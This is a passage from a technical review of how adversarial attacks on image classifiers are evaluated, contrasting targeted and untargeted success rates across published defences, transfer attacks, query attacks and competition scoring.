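| Adversarial training | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training with denoising layers | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| Local linearity | 72.7 | 47.0 | 0.4 |

The untargeted attack made the denoising network misclassify about 44% of the images it had initially classified correctly, but the last column alone would suggest that attacks on these networks almost never work. The targeted rate is also useless for ranking the networks, because it is the same for the last two, whose accuracies under the untargeted attack differ by eight points.

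The targeted rate is so low mainly because ImageNet has so many labels. By the formula derived earlier, 0.4% targeted success on the denoising network corresponds to about 6.5 reachable labels, out of 999, for each vulnerable image. This estimate is rough because the 0.4% rate comes from only four images.

### Why attackers and defenders need different tests

An attacker who makes the model assign a chosen wrong label to an image has shown more than that the model can misclassify it. A defender who shows that no allowed perturbation produces that label has ruled out only one wrong label, and on ImageNet 998 others remain. To claim robustness for the image, the defender has to show that no allowed perturbation produces any wrong label.

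In 2018, Athalye and colleagues considered targeted success the more meaningful measure of an attack on ImageNet, but noted that it is harder for a defender to argue robustness to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

Athalye and colleagues attacked two ImageNet defences, using 1,000 random test images with random targets, and reported both targeted success and accuracy. One defence transformed each image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression or by rebuilding it from patches of unaltered images. Its developers had reported accuracy of over 60% under attack for the best transformations. The other defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros, and its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their best attack. Athalye and colleagues reached 100% targeted success and 0% accuracy against both the strongest transformation and the random resizing. Their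 perturbations stayed within the smallest budget that the first defence's developers had considered, and within an L-infinity budget of 0.031 for the second. Because the targets were random, confusion between similar classes, such as dog breeds, cannot explain these results.

The argument assumes that every wrong label counts against the defender. Suppose instead that only one error does harm, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker then has to show that $R$ contains the harmful label, and the defender has to show that it doesn't, so neither goal is more demanding. Untargeted robustness would still be sufficient for the defender, but a network could lack it and still be safe from the harmful error. The defender's claim is still harder to prove, because a failed attack is only weak evidence that $R$ excludes the harmful label.

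Random targets are a poor test of this narrower claim. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels, and an attack can reach four wrong labels from every image, one of which is always the harmful one. An ideal attack would succeed 0.4% of the time on random targets but every time on the harmful label, so the evaluator has to target the harmful label.

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, scored an ImageNet defence by its accuracy under targeted attacks. Their method extends adversarial training by encouraging the network to give similar logits to an image $x_i$ and its adversarial version $x_i'$. For a batch of $m$ images, it adds this term to the training loss:

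$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_i')\big),$$

where $z$ is the list of logits, $D$ measures the L2 difference between two such lists and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" tested its defence with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and attacks that aimed at either a random label or the least-likely one. The lowest accuracy under any of its white-box attacks was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing term and 1.5% for the best earlier defence it listed. The paper used only targeted attacks, in both training and testing, and cited Athalye and colleagues' remark about similar dog breeds as the reason. It reported accuracy and not targeted success, so the other 72.1% of images may have been classified as the target or as any other wrong label.

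Their attacks used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, but the allowed range is 32/255 wide. An attack that begins at a random point may therefore run out of steps before it crosses the range.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Using the released evaluation code, they found that increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 greatly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With the same budget of 16/255 and random targets, this attack had a targeted success rate of 98.6% and left accuracy at 0.6%, so only 0.8% of images were classified as some other wrong label. An untargeted attack left accuracy at 0.1%.

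The targeted goal explains little of the inflated result, because a longer attack with the same kind of goal defeated the network, and dropping the target lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, with a dip close to the original image. Attacks on the defended network needed more steps but still succeeded. This looks like a mild case of gradient masking.

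Engstrom and colleagues may not have tested the same network as Kannan and colleagues, who acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they hadn't released. The 27.9% was also for an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for that type. The new attack thus refutes the claim that the released model is robust and leaves the published figures without good support, since ten steps are too few to establish robustness for any of these networks.

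Engstrom and colleagues also objected to using targeted attacks in training. Standard adversarial training uses untargeted attacks, and a network trained only on targeted ones may get little training against the errors that are easiest to cause. They added that Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted tests for evaluating attacks, and that this recommendation didn't justify using such tests to evaluate a defence.

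### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reported much higher accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget. They had noticed that small perturbations of the pixels produce strong noise in the network's internal features, so they added four blocks that smooth these features. In the best version, each block replaces each feature with a weighted average over all positions in the image. They trained the whole network on adversarial examples from 30-step PGD.

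The paper's headline accuracies are 55.7% under white-box PGD with ten steps and 42.6% with 2,000 steps. The attack's goal is described in the experiments section but not in the abstract. Each attack aimed at a random target, and the evaluators counted how many images the model still classified correctly. The headline figures are therefore accuracies under a targeted attack, not targeted success rates or accuracies under an untargeted attack.

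Qin and colleagues later attacked the published denoising network with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 7.5% under an untargeted attack, and attacks with random targets succeeded 38.0% of the time. If their targeted attack was about as strong as the 2,000-step one, the network would still have classified about 42.6% of images correctly under it, and the remaining 19% or so would have received a wrong label other than the target. This estimate is rough because Xie and colleagues used 50,000 images and Qin and colleagues only 1,000.

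This case differs from Adversarial Logit Pairing because the original targeted evaluation was fairly thorough. Accuracy fell from 55.7% after 10 steps to 45.5% after 100, and the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The 42.6% figure may be a good estimate of accuracy against random targets, but it overestimates robust accuracy by at least 35 points.

The attack's goal also affects how much the denoising blocks seem to help. With random targets and 2,000 steps, the blocks raised accuracy by 3.4 points, from 39.2% to 42.6%. Under the untargeted attack by Qin and colleagues, the difference was 1.2 points, or 12 images. Among the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with a budget of 4/255, the one without denoising was slightly more accurate.

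A budget of 16/255 may be too large for any of these numbers to come from a fair test. Qin and colleagues inspected some of the altered images and saw what looked like parts of objects from other classes superimposed on the original. If the change is that visible, the original label may not be the only reasonable answer, so a targeted success is less clearly an error.

### A targeted attack that barely affected an undefended network

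Low targeted success can also come from a fault in the attack. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, tested Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% clean accuracy. With random targets, the attack left accuracy at 84.0%, or 85.7% when it aimed for high-confidence errors. The untargeted version reduced accuracy to 8.5%. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones.

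But in Carlini and Wagner's own tests, the attack reached the target on every CIFAR-10 image, which would leave accuracy at zero. Carlini and Wagner counted images that got the chosen label, whereas Lindqvist counted those that kept the true one. This difference in scoring can't explain the gap between the results, because if 84.0% of images kept their true label, at most 16.0% can have reached their target.

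The number of iterations is also an unlikely cause. Lindqvist used 1,000 by default. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes tests in which the L2 attack also used 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000, and targeted success on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was still nearly 100%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) also reports a 100% success rate for attacks on eleven networks, four of them trained on CIFAR.

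Lindqvist's network wasn't especially robust either, since the untargeted attack worked on it. The remaining explanation is the set-up of the targeted attack. On MNIST too, accuracy after the targeted L2 attacks (98.3% and 99.0%) was close to clean accuracy (99.1%), as one would expect if the searches usually failed and the software then returned the original image. A mistake in how the attack received its target labels could produce this pattern, but that is a guess, because Lindqvist doesn't discuss the cause. Because the attack has no perturbation budget, its failure on an undefended network points to a fault in the attack, not to robustness.

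Targeted PGD, which Lindqvist ran with a different software library, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.9%. Untargeted PGD unsurprisingly reduced it more, to 10.9%. The dispute over which attacks are "stronger" is partly about what the word means. Engstrom and colleagues call a targeted attack stronger because it does something more difficult, while Lindqvist calls an untargeted attack stronger because it causes more errors.

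A working targeted attack would have been especially useful against Lindqvist's own defence, Target Training. In its simplest form, Target Training trains the network on every CIFAR-10 training image twice, once with its true label $i$ and once with an extra label $i+10$. To classify an image, the network adds the probabilities of the two labels for each class. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack left accuracy at 84.8%, slightly above the undefended network's clean accuracy.

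Lindqvist also attacked the network with its final addition step removed, so that it had 20 labels, and then tested the altered images on the full network, where accuracy was 84.7%. But the 20-label network has learned two labels for the same images, so a tiny change is probably enough to switch from $i$ to $i+10$. The attack then counts as a success on the 20-label network, while the full network adds the two probabilities and still gives the right answer. An attack aimed at one of the other 18 labels would avoid this problem. Lindqvist's targeted Carlini-Wagner attack can't replace that test, because it failed even without a defence.

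The untargeted results already suggest that the attack's search failed. Increasing the iterations from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy from 84.76% to 84.88%, which Lindqvist presents as a point in the defence's favour. With 10,000 iterations and no limit on the size of the change, the attack should have brought accuracy close to zero.

### Defences that answer at random

A randomised defence may give the same altered image different labels on different runs, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose an image has an 80% chance of getting its target label on each run, so an attacker with one try succeeds 80% of the time. In ten independent runs, the target label is almost certain to appear at least once, but has only an 11% chance of appearing in all ten.

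The appropriate count depends on the attacker. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition login may need only one success in many attempts, while someone who wants a car to misread a sign may have to fool the classifier on nearly every video frame.

Athalye and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful only if all ten runs gave a wrong label. This rule favours the defence, because a single correct answer counts as correct classification. In the example, accuracy under this rule would be about 80%, although only 15% of the individual answers are right. The random-resizing defence still had an accuracy of 0%, with 100% targeted success. Another defence, which randomly sets some of a CIFAR-10 network's internal values to zero, had an accuracy below 10% with an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

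Randomness can also make an attack look weak because the gradient changes from run to run. The developers of the second defence had tested it with a single gradient step, while Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step. The developers of the random-resizing defence had optimised their attack for a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, so it worked poorly on others. They thought searching over many more patterns was computationally impossible, but averaging over randomly drawn patterns was enough.

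A defence can lower targeted success with almost no increase in correct answers. Suppose an attack always makes a classifier with 1,000 labels output the target label. If the defender replaces half of the answers with random labels, targeted success falls from 100% to about 50%, but accuracy rises only from zero to 0.05%.

### Defences that may refuse to answer

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and refuse to classify them. Refusal is a fourth possible outcome, besides the true label, the target label and another wrong label. Suppose that after an attack on 1,000 images, the classifier gives 300 their true label, 50 their target label and 150 another wrong label, and refuses the other 500. Targeted success is 5% of all images, or 10% of those the classifier labelled. Accuracy is 30% if only true labels count as correct, but 80% if refusals do too. If refusals don't count as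 correct, 1 minus accuracy is 70%, although only 20% of images got a wrong label.

Whether a refusal should count as a successful attack depends on its consequences. A bank camera that returns no identity for a burglar has done its job, but a car that returns no label for a stop sign may drive on. An attacker may want the car to do this, so the evaluator should treat refusal as another possible target in that case.

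A classifier that refuses every input has a targeted success rate of zero, so the evaluator also has to report how often the classifier refuses unaltered inputs. One reasonable rule is to accept refusals of altered images but count refusals of unaltered ones as errors.

An attacker who needs the system to return the chosen label must also avoid triggering the detector, so an attack that ignores the detector may understate the threat, although such an attack sometimes succeeds. Athalye and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours, though its developers had emphasised that it was not intended as a defence. They created high-confidence adversarial examples for the original classifier without accounting for the detector, and the detector failed to recognise them.

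## How does the gap change with the attacker's knowledge and budget?

Targeted success usually falls faster than untargeted success as an attacker's access to the model decreases. With full access and no limit on the size of the change, Carlini and Wagner reached every target, though doing so took a larger perturbation. An attacker who has to compute the perturbation on a different model may still cause errors on most images but get the chosen label on few of them.

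### The gap at different perturbation budgets

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate over the whole range of budgets rather than reporting it at a single budget. If an attack looks for the smallest change that works, the evaluator runs it once and counts, for each budget $\epsilon$, the images whose change is no larger than $\epsilon$. If an attack needs a budget set in advance, the evaluator searches for the smallest budget at which it works on each image. Either way, the curve reaches 50% at the median distance between the original images and their adversarial versions.

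Write $U(\epsilon)$ for the untargeted curve and $T(\epsilon)$ for the targeted one. If the chosen label takes $r$ times the distance of the nearest wrong label on every image, then

$$T(\epsilon) = U(\epsilon / r).$$

Suppose the smallest change an untargeted attack needs is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across inputs, and a targeted attack always needs twice that distance ($r = 2$). At a budget of 0.2, the untargeted attack succeeds on 10% of inputs and the targeted attack on 5%. At a budget of 2, the rates are 100% and 50%, and at a budget of 4, both are 100%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 50 and then falls to zero, even though $r$ stays the same.

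Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured both distances on the same six networks. Their white-box attack begins with an image that already has a suitable wrong label, such as a real photograph of a truck. It moves toward the original photograph until it reaches the boundary where the label changes, and then uses gradients to follow this boundary to a point closer to the original. For a targeted attack, the boundary is where the chosen label's score equals the true label's. These are the median L2 distances over 1,000 images per network:

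| Network | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| Provable defence, MNIST | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| Defensive distillation, MNIST | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial Logit Pairing, 64-pixel ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |

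The ratio for Adversarial Logit Pairing is 7.0 with Carlini and Wagner's attack but 3.9 with the faster DDN attack. Each attack gives only an upper limit on the shortest distance, so the ratio is too high if the attack overestimates the targeted distance by a larger factor than the untargeted one, and too low in the opposite case. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all three attacks give a ratio of about 1.6.

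Brendel and colleagues chose a separate L-infinity budget for each attack goal, aiming for an accuracy of roughly 50%, so their accuracies alone don't show which attack is stronger. On the same CIFAR-10 network, they report an accuracy of 57.0% for the untargeted attack with a budget of 0.03, and 37.6% for the targeted attack with a budget of 0.06. On ResNet-50, accuracy is 37.0% for both attacks, but the budget is 0.0006 for the untargeted attack and 0.002 for the targeted one. The targeted attack therefore needed 3.3 times the budget to reach the same accuracy.

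The ranking of two defences can also reverse as the budget changes. Dong and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks, one with standard adversarial training and one with a variant called TRADES. Under white-box attack, the TRADES network was more accurate than the other at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

Their targeted and untargeted success curves also use different denominators. The untargeted rate covers only images that the network initially classified correctly, while the targeted rate covers all images. This matters little for an accurate network, but their Adversarial Logit Pairing network classified only 49.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, so its untargeted rate excludes about half of the images in its targeted rate.

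### What a query reveals about the chosen label

A white-box attacker can calculate how every pixel affects the logit of the chosen label in one pass through the network and back. The attacker's compute budget is then the number of passes, which an evaluator can plot against success, as with the perturbation budget. Brendel and colleagues' L2 attack got close to its final distance after about 10 to 20 passes, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred. Under the L-infinity norm, PGD was slightly ahead for the first few passes because Brendel and colleagues' attack did not yet have a starting point on the boundary. Which attack looks stronger therefore depends on how many passes the evaluator allows.

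Some query attackers see the probability of each label but not how the pixels affect it. They can estimate the gradient by trying random changes. If $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to change, a common estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{J(x+\sigma u_i) - J(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are random directions and $\sigma$ is a small step. Dong and colleagues used 100 directions, so each estimate took 200 queries. Their limit of 20,000 queries therefore allowed about 100 steps.

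A targeted attacker needs the chosen label's probability for this estimate. In the cat example from the start, "truck" has a probability of 0.006. If an online service returned only its top two labels, an attacker could see the probability of "cat" fall and that of "lynx" rise, but couldn't see the probability of "truck" until it reached the top two. This limit would hardly affect an untargeted attack.

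Dong and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks at every level of access. They plot the targeted results as curves and tabulate untargeted ones, which show how much the success of an attacker who accepts any error falls with each loss of access. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The white-box and transfer attacks are PGD without the random start. The query attack, NATTACK, learns which random perturbations tend to fool the network.

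| Network | White-box | Queries with scores | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 |
| Adversarial training | 48.3 | 48.6 | 70.2 |
| TRADES | 56.8 | 55.8 | 72.2 |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5 | 48.6 | 60.0 |

For the first three networks, an attacker with 20,000 queries did about as well without gradients as with them. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network, which makes comparisons between two queries unreliable. Another query attack lowered the ensemble's accuracy only from 86.1% on clean inputs to 79.7%. The transfer attack did much worse than the white-box attack on every network. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network as the substitute for all the others, and a better-matched substitute might have helped.

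The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues also used scores rather than gradients. Its targeted success rate was far below its untargeted rate, but this gap may be due more to the one-pixel limit than to the lack of gradients.

Attackers who see only the predicted label have even less information. The model labels every slightly altered version of the cat photograph "cat", with no sign of whether "truck" has become more likely. These attackers usually start from an image that already gets a wanted label and take random steps toward the original, keeping only the steps that still produce a wanted label. In Dong and colleagues' tests, an untargeted attack could start from random noise, while a targeted one started from an image that the model already gave the target label. A targeted attacker can also keep fewer steps, because an image labeled "lynx" is acceptable to someone who wants any error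 but not to someone who wants "truck".

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had a separate track for targeted attacks with this kind of access. *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose method came second in that track, reports that the organisers continually tested attacks against the current top five defended models, and defences against the top five attacks. Most of the winning attackers used PGD transfer attacks computed on large groups of adversarially trained networks, which showed them which direction to change the image in when the labels alone did not.

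### Why chosen labels transfer poorly

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that it was easy to produce untargeted adversarial examples that transferred between large networks, but that targeted ones made with the methods of the time almost never transferred with their target label.

For example, suppose the substitute and the attacked model both give the cat photograph logits of 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "lynx" and 0.3 for "truck", the target. On the substitute, the perturbation lowers "cat" by 3.0 and raises "truck" by 4.0, so "truck" wins with 4.3. On the attacked model, suppose each change is only 40% as large. "Cat" falls to 3.8 and "truck" rises to 1.9, so "lynx" wins with 4.2. The attack causes an error on both models but produces the target label only on the substitute.

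The attacker can compensate by continuing to optimize the perturbation after the substitute already classifies the image as "truck". If the perturbation raised the "truck" score by 10.0 on the substitute, 40% of that increase would bring the score to 4.3 on the attacked model, just above "lynx". Further steps can therefore help a targeted transfer attack long after the substitute's prediction has stopped changing, provided the budget leaves room for them.

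Liu and colleagues got many targeted examples to transfer by computing them on several networks at once. A perturbation that makes all of them output the target label, such as "truck", is less likely to depend on the details of any one network. They also used examples made this way to attack Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose inner workings they couldn't see.

The success of a targeted transfer attack also depends on the pair of networks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) tested cross-entropy attacks with random targets. Examples computed on a ResNet-50 reached their target 44.9% of the time on DenseNet-121, 30.5% on VGG16 and 3.9% on Inception-v3. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the rate was 19.0%. A method that adjusts the finished examples and averages the results raised the first three rates to 66.3%, 60.2% and 13.6%. By late 2024, targeted attacks often transferred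 between some pairs of networks, but they were still hard to transfer to Inception-v3 from either ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121.

Average transfer rates also hide differences between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) calculated an expected transfer rate for each starting image. For targeted attacks, the mean was only 0.02, and no image exceeded 0.6. Even for untargeted attacks, very few images reached 0.8. An attacker with one attempt on a particular image would therefore have had little assurance of success with either type of attack.

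### Substitutes trained on the model's answers

Query access can improve a transfer attack if the attacker uses the target network's outputs to train the substitute. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave their attacker between 1% and 100% of a CIFAR-10 network's training images. The attacker replaced the original labels with labels obtained by querying the network, then trained a substitute on the relabeled images. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

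They report the share of adversarial examples that the attacked network "correctly identifies". Subtracting this from 100% gives the untargeted success rate, but only an upper limit on targeted success. For the undefended network, the figures are:

| Training images available | Untargeted success | Targeted success, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 40.3% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 17.4% |
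| 75% | 60.8% | 17.8% |
| 100% | 74.1% | 22.3% |

The gap in percentage points widens as the substitute improves, because untargeted success rises much faster than targeted success. It is about 18 to 21 points with 1% of the images and at least 52 with all of them. A substitute trained on the original labels, without any queries, had an untargeted success rate of 61.6% and a targeted rate of at most 14.7%. Training on the attacked model's answers instead raised the untargeted rate by 12.5 points.

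Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred badly in these tests. Even with all the training images, its untargeted version fooled the undefended network only 1.4% of the time. The attack searches for the smallest change that fools the substitute, which makes it excellent for measuring white-box distances, but its examples probably end up too close to the substitute's boundary to cross another network's.

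The attacker's goal also affects how useful a defence appears. Buffer Zones, the strongest defence in *Beware the Black-Box*, refuses to label an image if several networks disagree about it. When the attacker had all the training images, Buffer Zones raised the reported accuracy from 25.9% to 92.6% under the untargeted momentum attack. Under the targeted attack, accuracy rose only from 77.7% to 98.0%, because the undefended network already resisted most attempts. The defence reduced clean accuracy by 17 points, which looks much harder to justify from the targeted result alone.

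Another defence, which represents labels with error-correcting codes, raised accuracy under untargeted PGD from 37.4% to 40.7% but lowered it under targeted PGD from 84.8% to 79.4%. The small improvement could be due to chance, but evaluators who each ran only one of these attacks could still reach opposite conclusions about whether the defence helps.

### Success on the substitute and success on the target model

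A transfer attack can fail on the substitute model as well as on the attacked model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) therefore reports two conditional rates alongside the usual error and targeted success rates. The untargeted transfer rate is the share of examples that fool the attacked model among those that fooled the substitute. The targeted transfer rate is the share classified as the target class by the attacked model among those the substitute classified that way.

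The targeted transfer rate counts only examples that produce the target label on the substitute model, so it can be high even when the attack rarely succeeds. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images produces the target label on the substitute for ten of them, and nine of those also produce it on the attacked model. The transfer rate is 90%, but the attack succeeded on only 0.9% of the images. Another attack might succeed on the substitute for 800 images and on the attacked model for 80 of those. Its transfer rate is only 10%, but it gives the attacker nearly nine times as many successes. The transfer rate is useful for studying why examples transfer, but an evaluator measuring the threat has to count every attempt, unless the attacker can test examples on the substitute first and send only the ones that work.

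*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports almost identical mean success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks, at 87.06% and 87.07%. This would be surprising if a targeted attack on another network had to produce the chosen label to succeed, but not if any wrong label counted. Without a separate count of chosen labels, these rates are not evidence that the gap between targeted and untargeted success has closed. The same study found that adversarial examples computed on simpler networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer better than those from more complex ones, so the most accurate substitute network isn't necessarily the best for an attacker.

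### Targets that the substitute doesn't know

In the attacks so far, the substitute and the attacked model have had the same labels. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) removed this assumption too in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*. Their attacker wants a label that the substitute was not trained on, and the two models may also have different training data. The attacker finds closely related labels on the substitute and changes the image so that its internal features resemble the features for those labels. For example, an attacker who wants "truck" might use a substitute that has the labels "bus" and "tractor".

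Inkawhich and colleagues showed that targeted attacks can succeed even when the attacker's model and the target model have different lists of labels. They tested three settings, which differed in how similar the two lists were. Starting query attacks from the resulting examples also made them succeed more often and with fewer queries. Keeping the list of labels secret is therefore not enough to prevent a targeted attack.

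Targets can also be much more specific than a label. A speech recogniser returns a sentence, and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) estimates that there are about $10^{26}$ possible sequences of five English words, compared with ten labels on CIFAR-10. It proposes that attacks with more precise targets transfer less well, even if white-box success stays high. If so, targeted attacks on speech recognisers transfer poorly partly because they must produce an exact transcription. An attack that needed only one word somewhere in the output might transfer better.

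The same question arises for vision-language models, which take an image and return text such as a caption, because the evaluator has to decide which captions count as the target. Suppose an attacker wants ten cat photographs to get the caption "a red truck on a street". Four of the resulting captions mention a truck, including one that matches the target word for word, and seven no longer mention a cat. Targeted success is 10% if only an exact match counts and 40% if any mention of a truck counts, while untargeted success is 70%.

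Captions also break the rule that every attacked input has exactly one of three outcomes. "A cat sitting in a truck" mentions both the true object and the target, so accuracy and targeted success can add up to more than 100%. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring the caption to mention the target and omit the original object, but this stricter goal lowers the success rate. A person or another model can judge whether the meaning matches, but this introduces the judge's own errors.

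### How the NIPS 2017 competition scored attacks

A competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference tested transfer attacks on a large scale, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the organisers provided 5,000 images similar to ImageNet's and set L-infinity budgets between 4 and 16 brightness steps. Each attack produced one altered version of each image, which the organisers ran through every submitted defence.

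According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image, and no points if it ran out of time. Write $d$ for a defence, $a$ for an attack, and $y_k$ and $t_k$ for the true and target labels of image $x_k$. The number of points was then

$$\text{untargeted: } \sum_{d}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[d(a(x_k)) \neq y_k], \qquad \text{targeted: } \sum_{d}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[d(a(x_k, t_k)) = t_k].$$

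A defence scored a point for each image it classified correctly, under both targeted and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack scored whenever the defence misclassified an image, so one of the two gained a point on every image. A targeted attack scored only when the defence predicted the target class, so neither gained a point if the defence predicted some other wrong class.

The momentum attack won both attack tracks. Its developers used eight networks together to compute untargeted examples. For targeted examples, they used two networks at perturbation budgets below 8 and five networks at larger budgets.

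Averaging over all attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence among 107 teams, reports 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks. Suppose a defence had an average accuracy of 50% under the untargeted attacks and 95% under the targeted ones. With every attack weighted equally, its overall accuracy would be about 69%. Adding more weak targeted attacks would raise that figure without making the defence safer.

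The organisers also calculated worst-case scores after the competition. A defence's score was its lowest accuracy under any attack, and an untargeted attack's score was its lowest error rate against any defence. Every targeted attack scored zero, meaning there was at least one defence against which it never reached its target, so the organisers considered the calculation useless for these attacks. A single unusual defence can produce a zero for every attack, so the scores don't show that targeted attacks failed against most defences.

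### One perturbation for many inputs

Sometimes an attacker knows the model but can't compute a new perturbation for every input. The attacker may then reuse one perturbation $\delta$ on all of them, which can never do better than choosing a separate $\delta_i$ for each:

$$\max_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i+\delta)=t] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i}\mathbf{1}[C(x_i+\delta_i)=t].$$

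The same inequality holds for untargeted attacks, but they are less constrained because any wrong label counts as a success. For example, one perturbation can succeed by making the model label a cat as a lynx and a ship as a plane. In a targeted attack, the perturbation must move every input into the target class's region.

*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) studies a classifier that identifies how a radio transmitter encodes its message. A jammer might use such a classifier to recognise which signals to disrupt, and the transmitter can add a perturbation to its signal to evade the classifier. Radio devices may handle ten million samples per second, which leaves no time to run PGD on each signal, but adding a stored perturbation is fast enough.

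One study compared three attacks on a network that distinguished 24 classes of signal: PGD, which computed a separate perturbation for each signal, a single perturbation for all signals, and one perturbation for each true class. All three greatly reduced accuracy, while random noise of the same size had little effect. The same stored perturbation made the network mistake one signal for "32 APSK" and a signal from another class for "4 ASK", which is a different encoding.

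At small budgets, the perturbations shared within each class reduced accuracy more than PGD did. By the inequality above, this can't happen with a perfect search, because the class's shared perturbation is also available to PGD. PGD's 50 steps must have missed better solutions, so these results probably understate what an attacker could do with a separate perturbation for each signal.

Making the network output a chosen class was much harder. Sandler and colleagues made targeted perturbations for each of the 24 classes and measured, for every pair of true class $s$ and target $t$, the share of signals from $s$ that the network labelled $t$. PGD was far more successful than either kind of reused perturbation. The reused perturbations mostly pushed signals into a few classes regardless of the target, most often into one form of amplitude modulation.

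The gap is extreme if a perturbation makes the network give every signal the same label. With 24 equally common classes, the error rate is 23/24, or about 96%. If the attacker chooses a random wrong label as the target for each signal, only 1/24 of the signals, about 4%, get their target label. But an attacker who wants that one label succeeds on every signal from the other 23 classes. An average over targets would hide this threat, so the evaluator should report the success rate for each pair of true and target classes.

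A reused perturbation also doesn't require the attacker to know when the signal begins. Sandler and colleagues broadcast one from a separate device without synchronising it with the transmitter, and it was only moderately less effective. This is a serious attack for hiding from a jammer, since any wrong label may be enough, but it would be much less useful for making the signal pass as one particular type.

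### Matching the metric to the attacker

The gaps in the following table come from different models, datasets and budgets, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| What the attacker can do | Gap between any label and a chosen one | Metric that answers the security question |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model's gradients | 1.4 to 5.7 times the median L2 distance (Brendel and colleagues) | Robust accuracy if any error is harmful; success on the harmful label if only one is |
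| Query the model and see scores | 68.71% against 19.82% with one pixel (Su and colleagues) | Success at the attacker's goal within the number of queries the system allows |
| Query the model and see only labels | No single figure; a targeted search needs a starting image with the chosen label | Success at the attacker's goal for a given number of queries and perturbation budget |
| Train a substitute on the model's answers | 74.1% against at most 22.3% (*Beware the Black-Box*) | Success on the attacked model, with the attacker's data and queries stated |
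| Train a substitute without queries | 61.6% against at most 14.7% (*Beware the Black-Box*) | Success on the attacked model over all attempts |
| Reuse one perturbation | Frequent errors, mostly in a few classes (Sandler and colleagues) | Accuracy if the attacker wants to avoid recognition; success for each pair of labels if the attacker wants to imitate a class |
| Alter an image to change a caption | Depends on which captions count | Share of captions that serve the attacker's purpose under a stated rule |

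## When can two success rates be compared?

An evaluator can credit a difference between two success rates to the attacks only if both attacks faced the same classifier under the same conditions. To compare two defences, the evaluator keeps the conditions and changes the classifier. Six conditions matter most:

| What must match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Inputs | An attack looks stronger on images that are already close to the classifier's boundary |
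| Denominator | One attack scores 55% over all images but 50% over the initially correct ones |
| Target rule | The fast gradient sign method reached all of the easiest targets on MNIST and none of the hardest |
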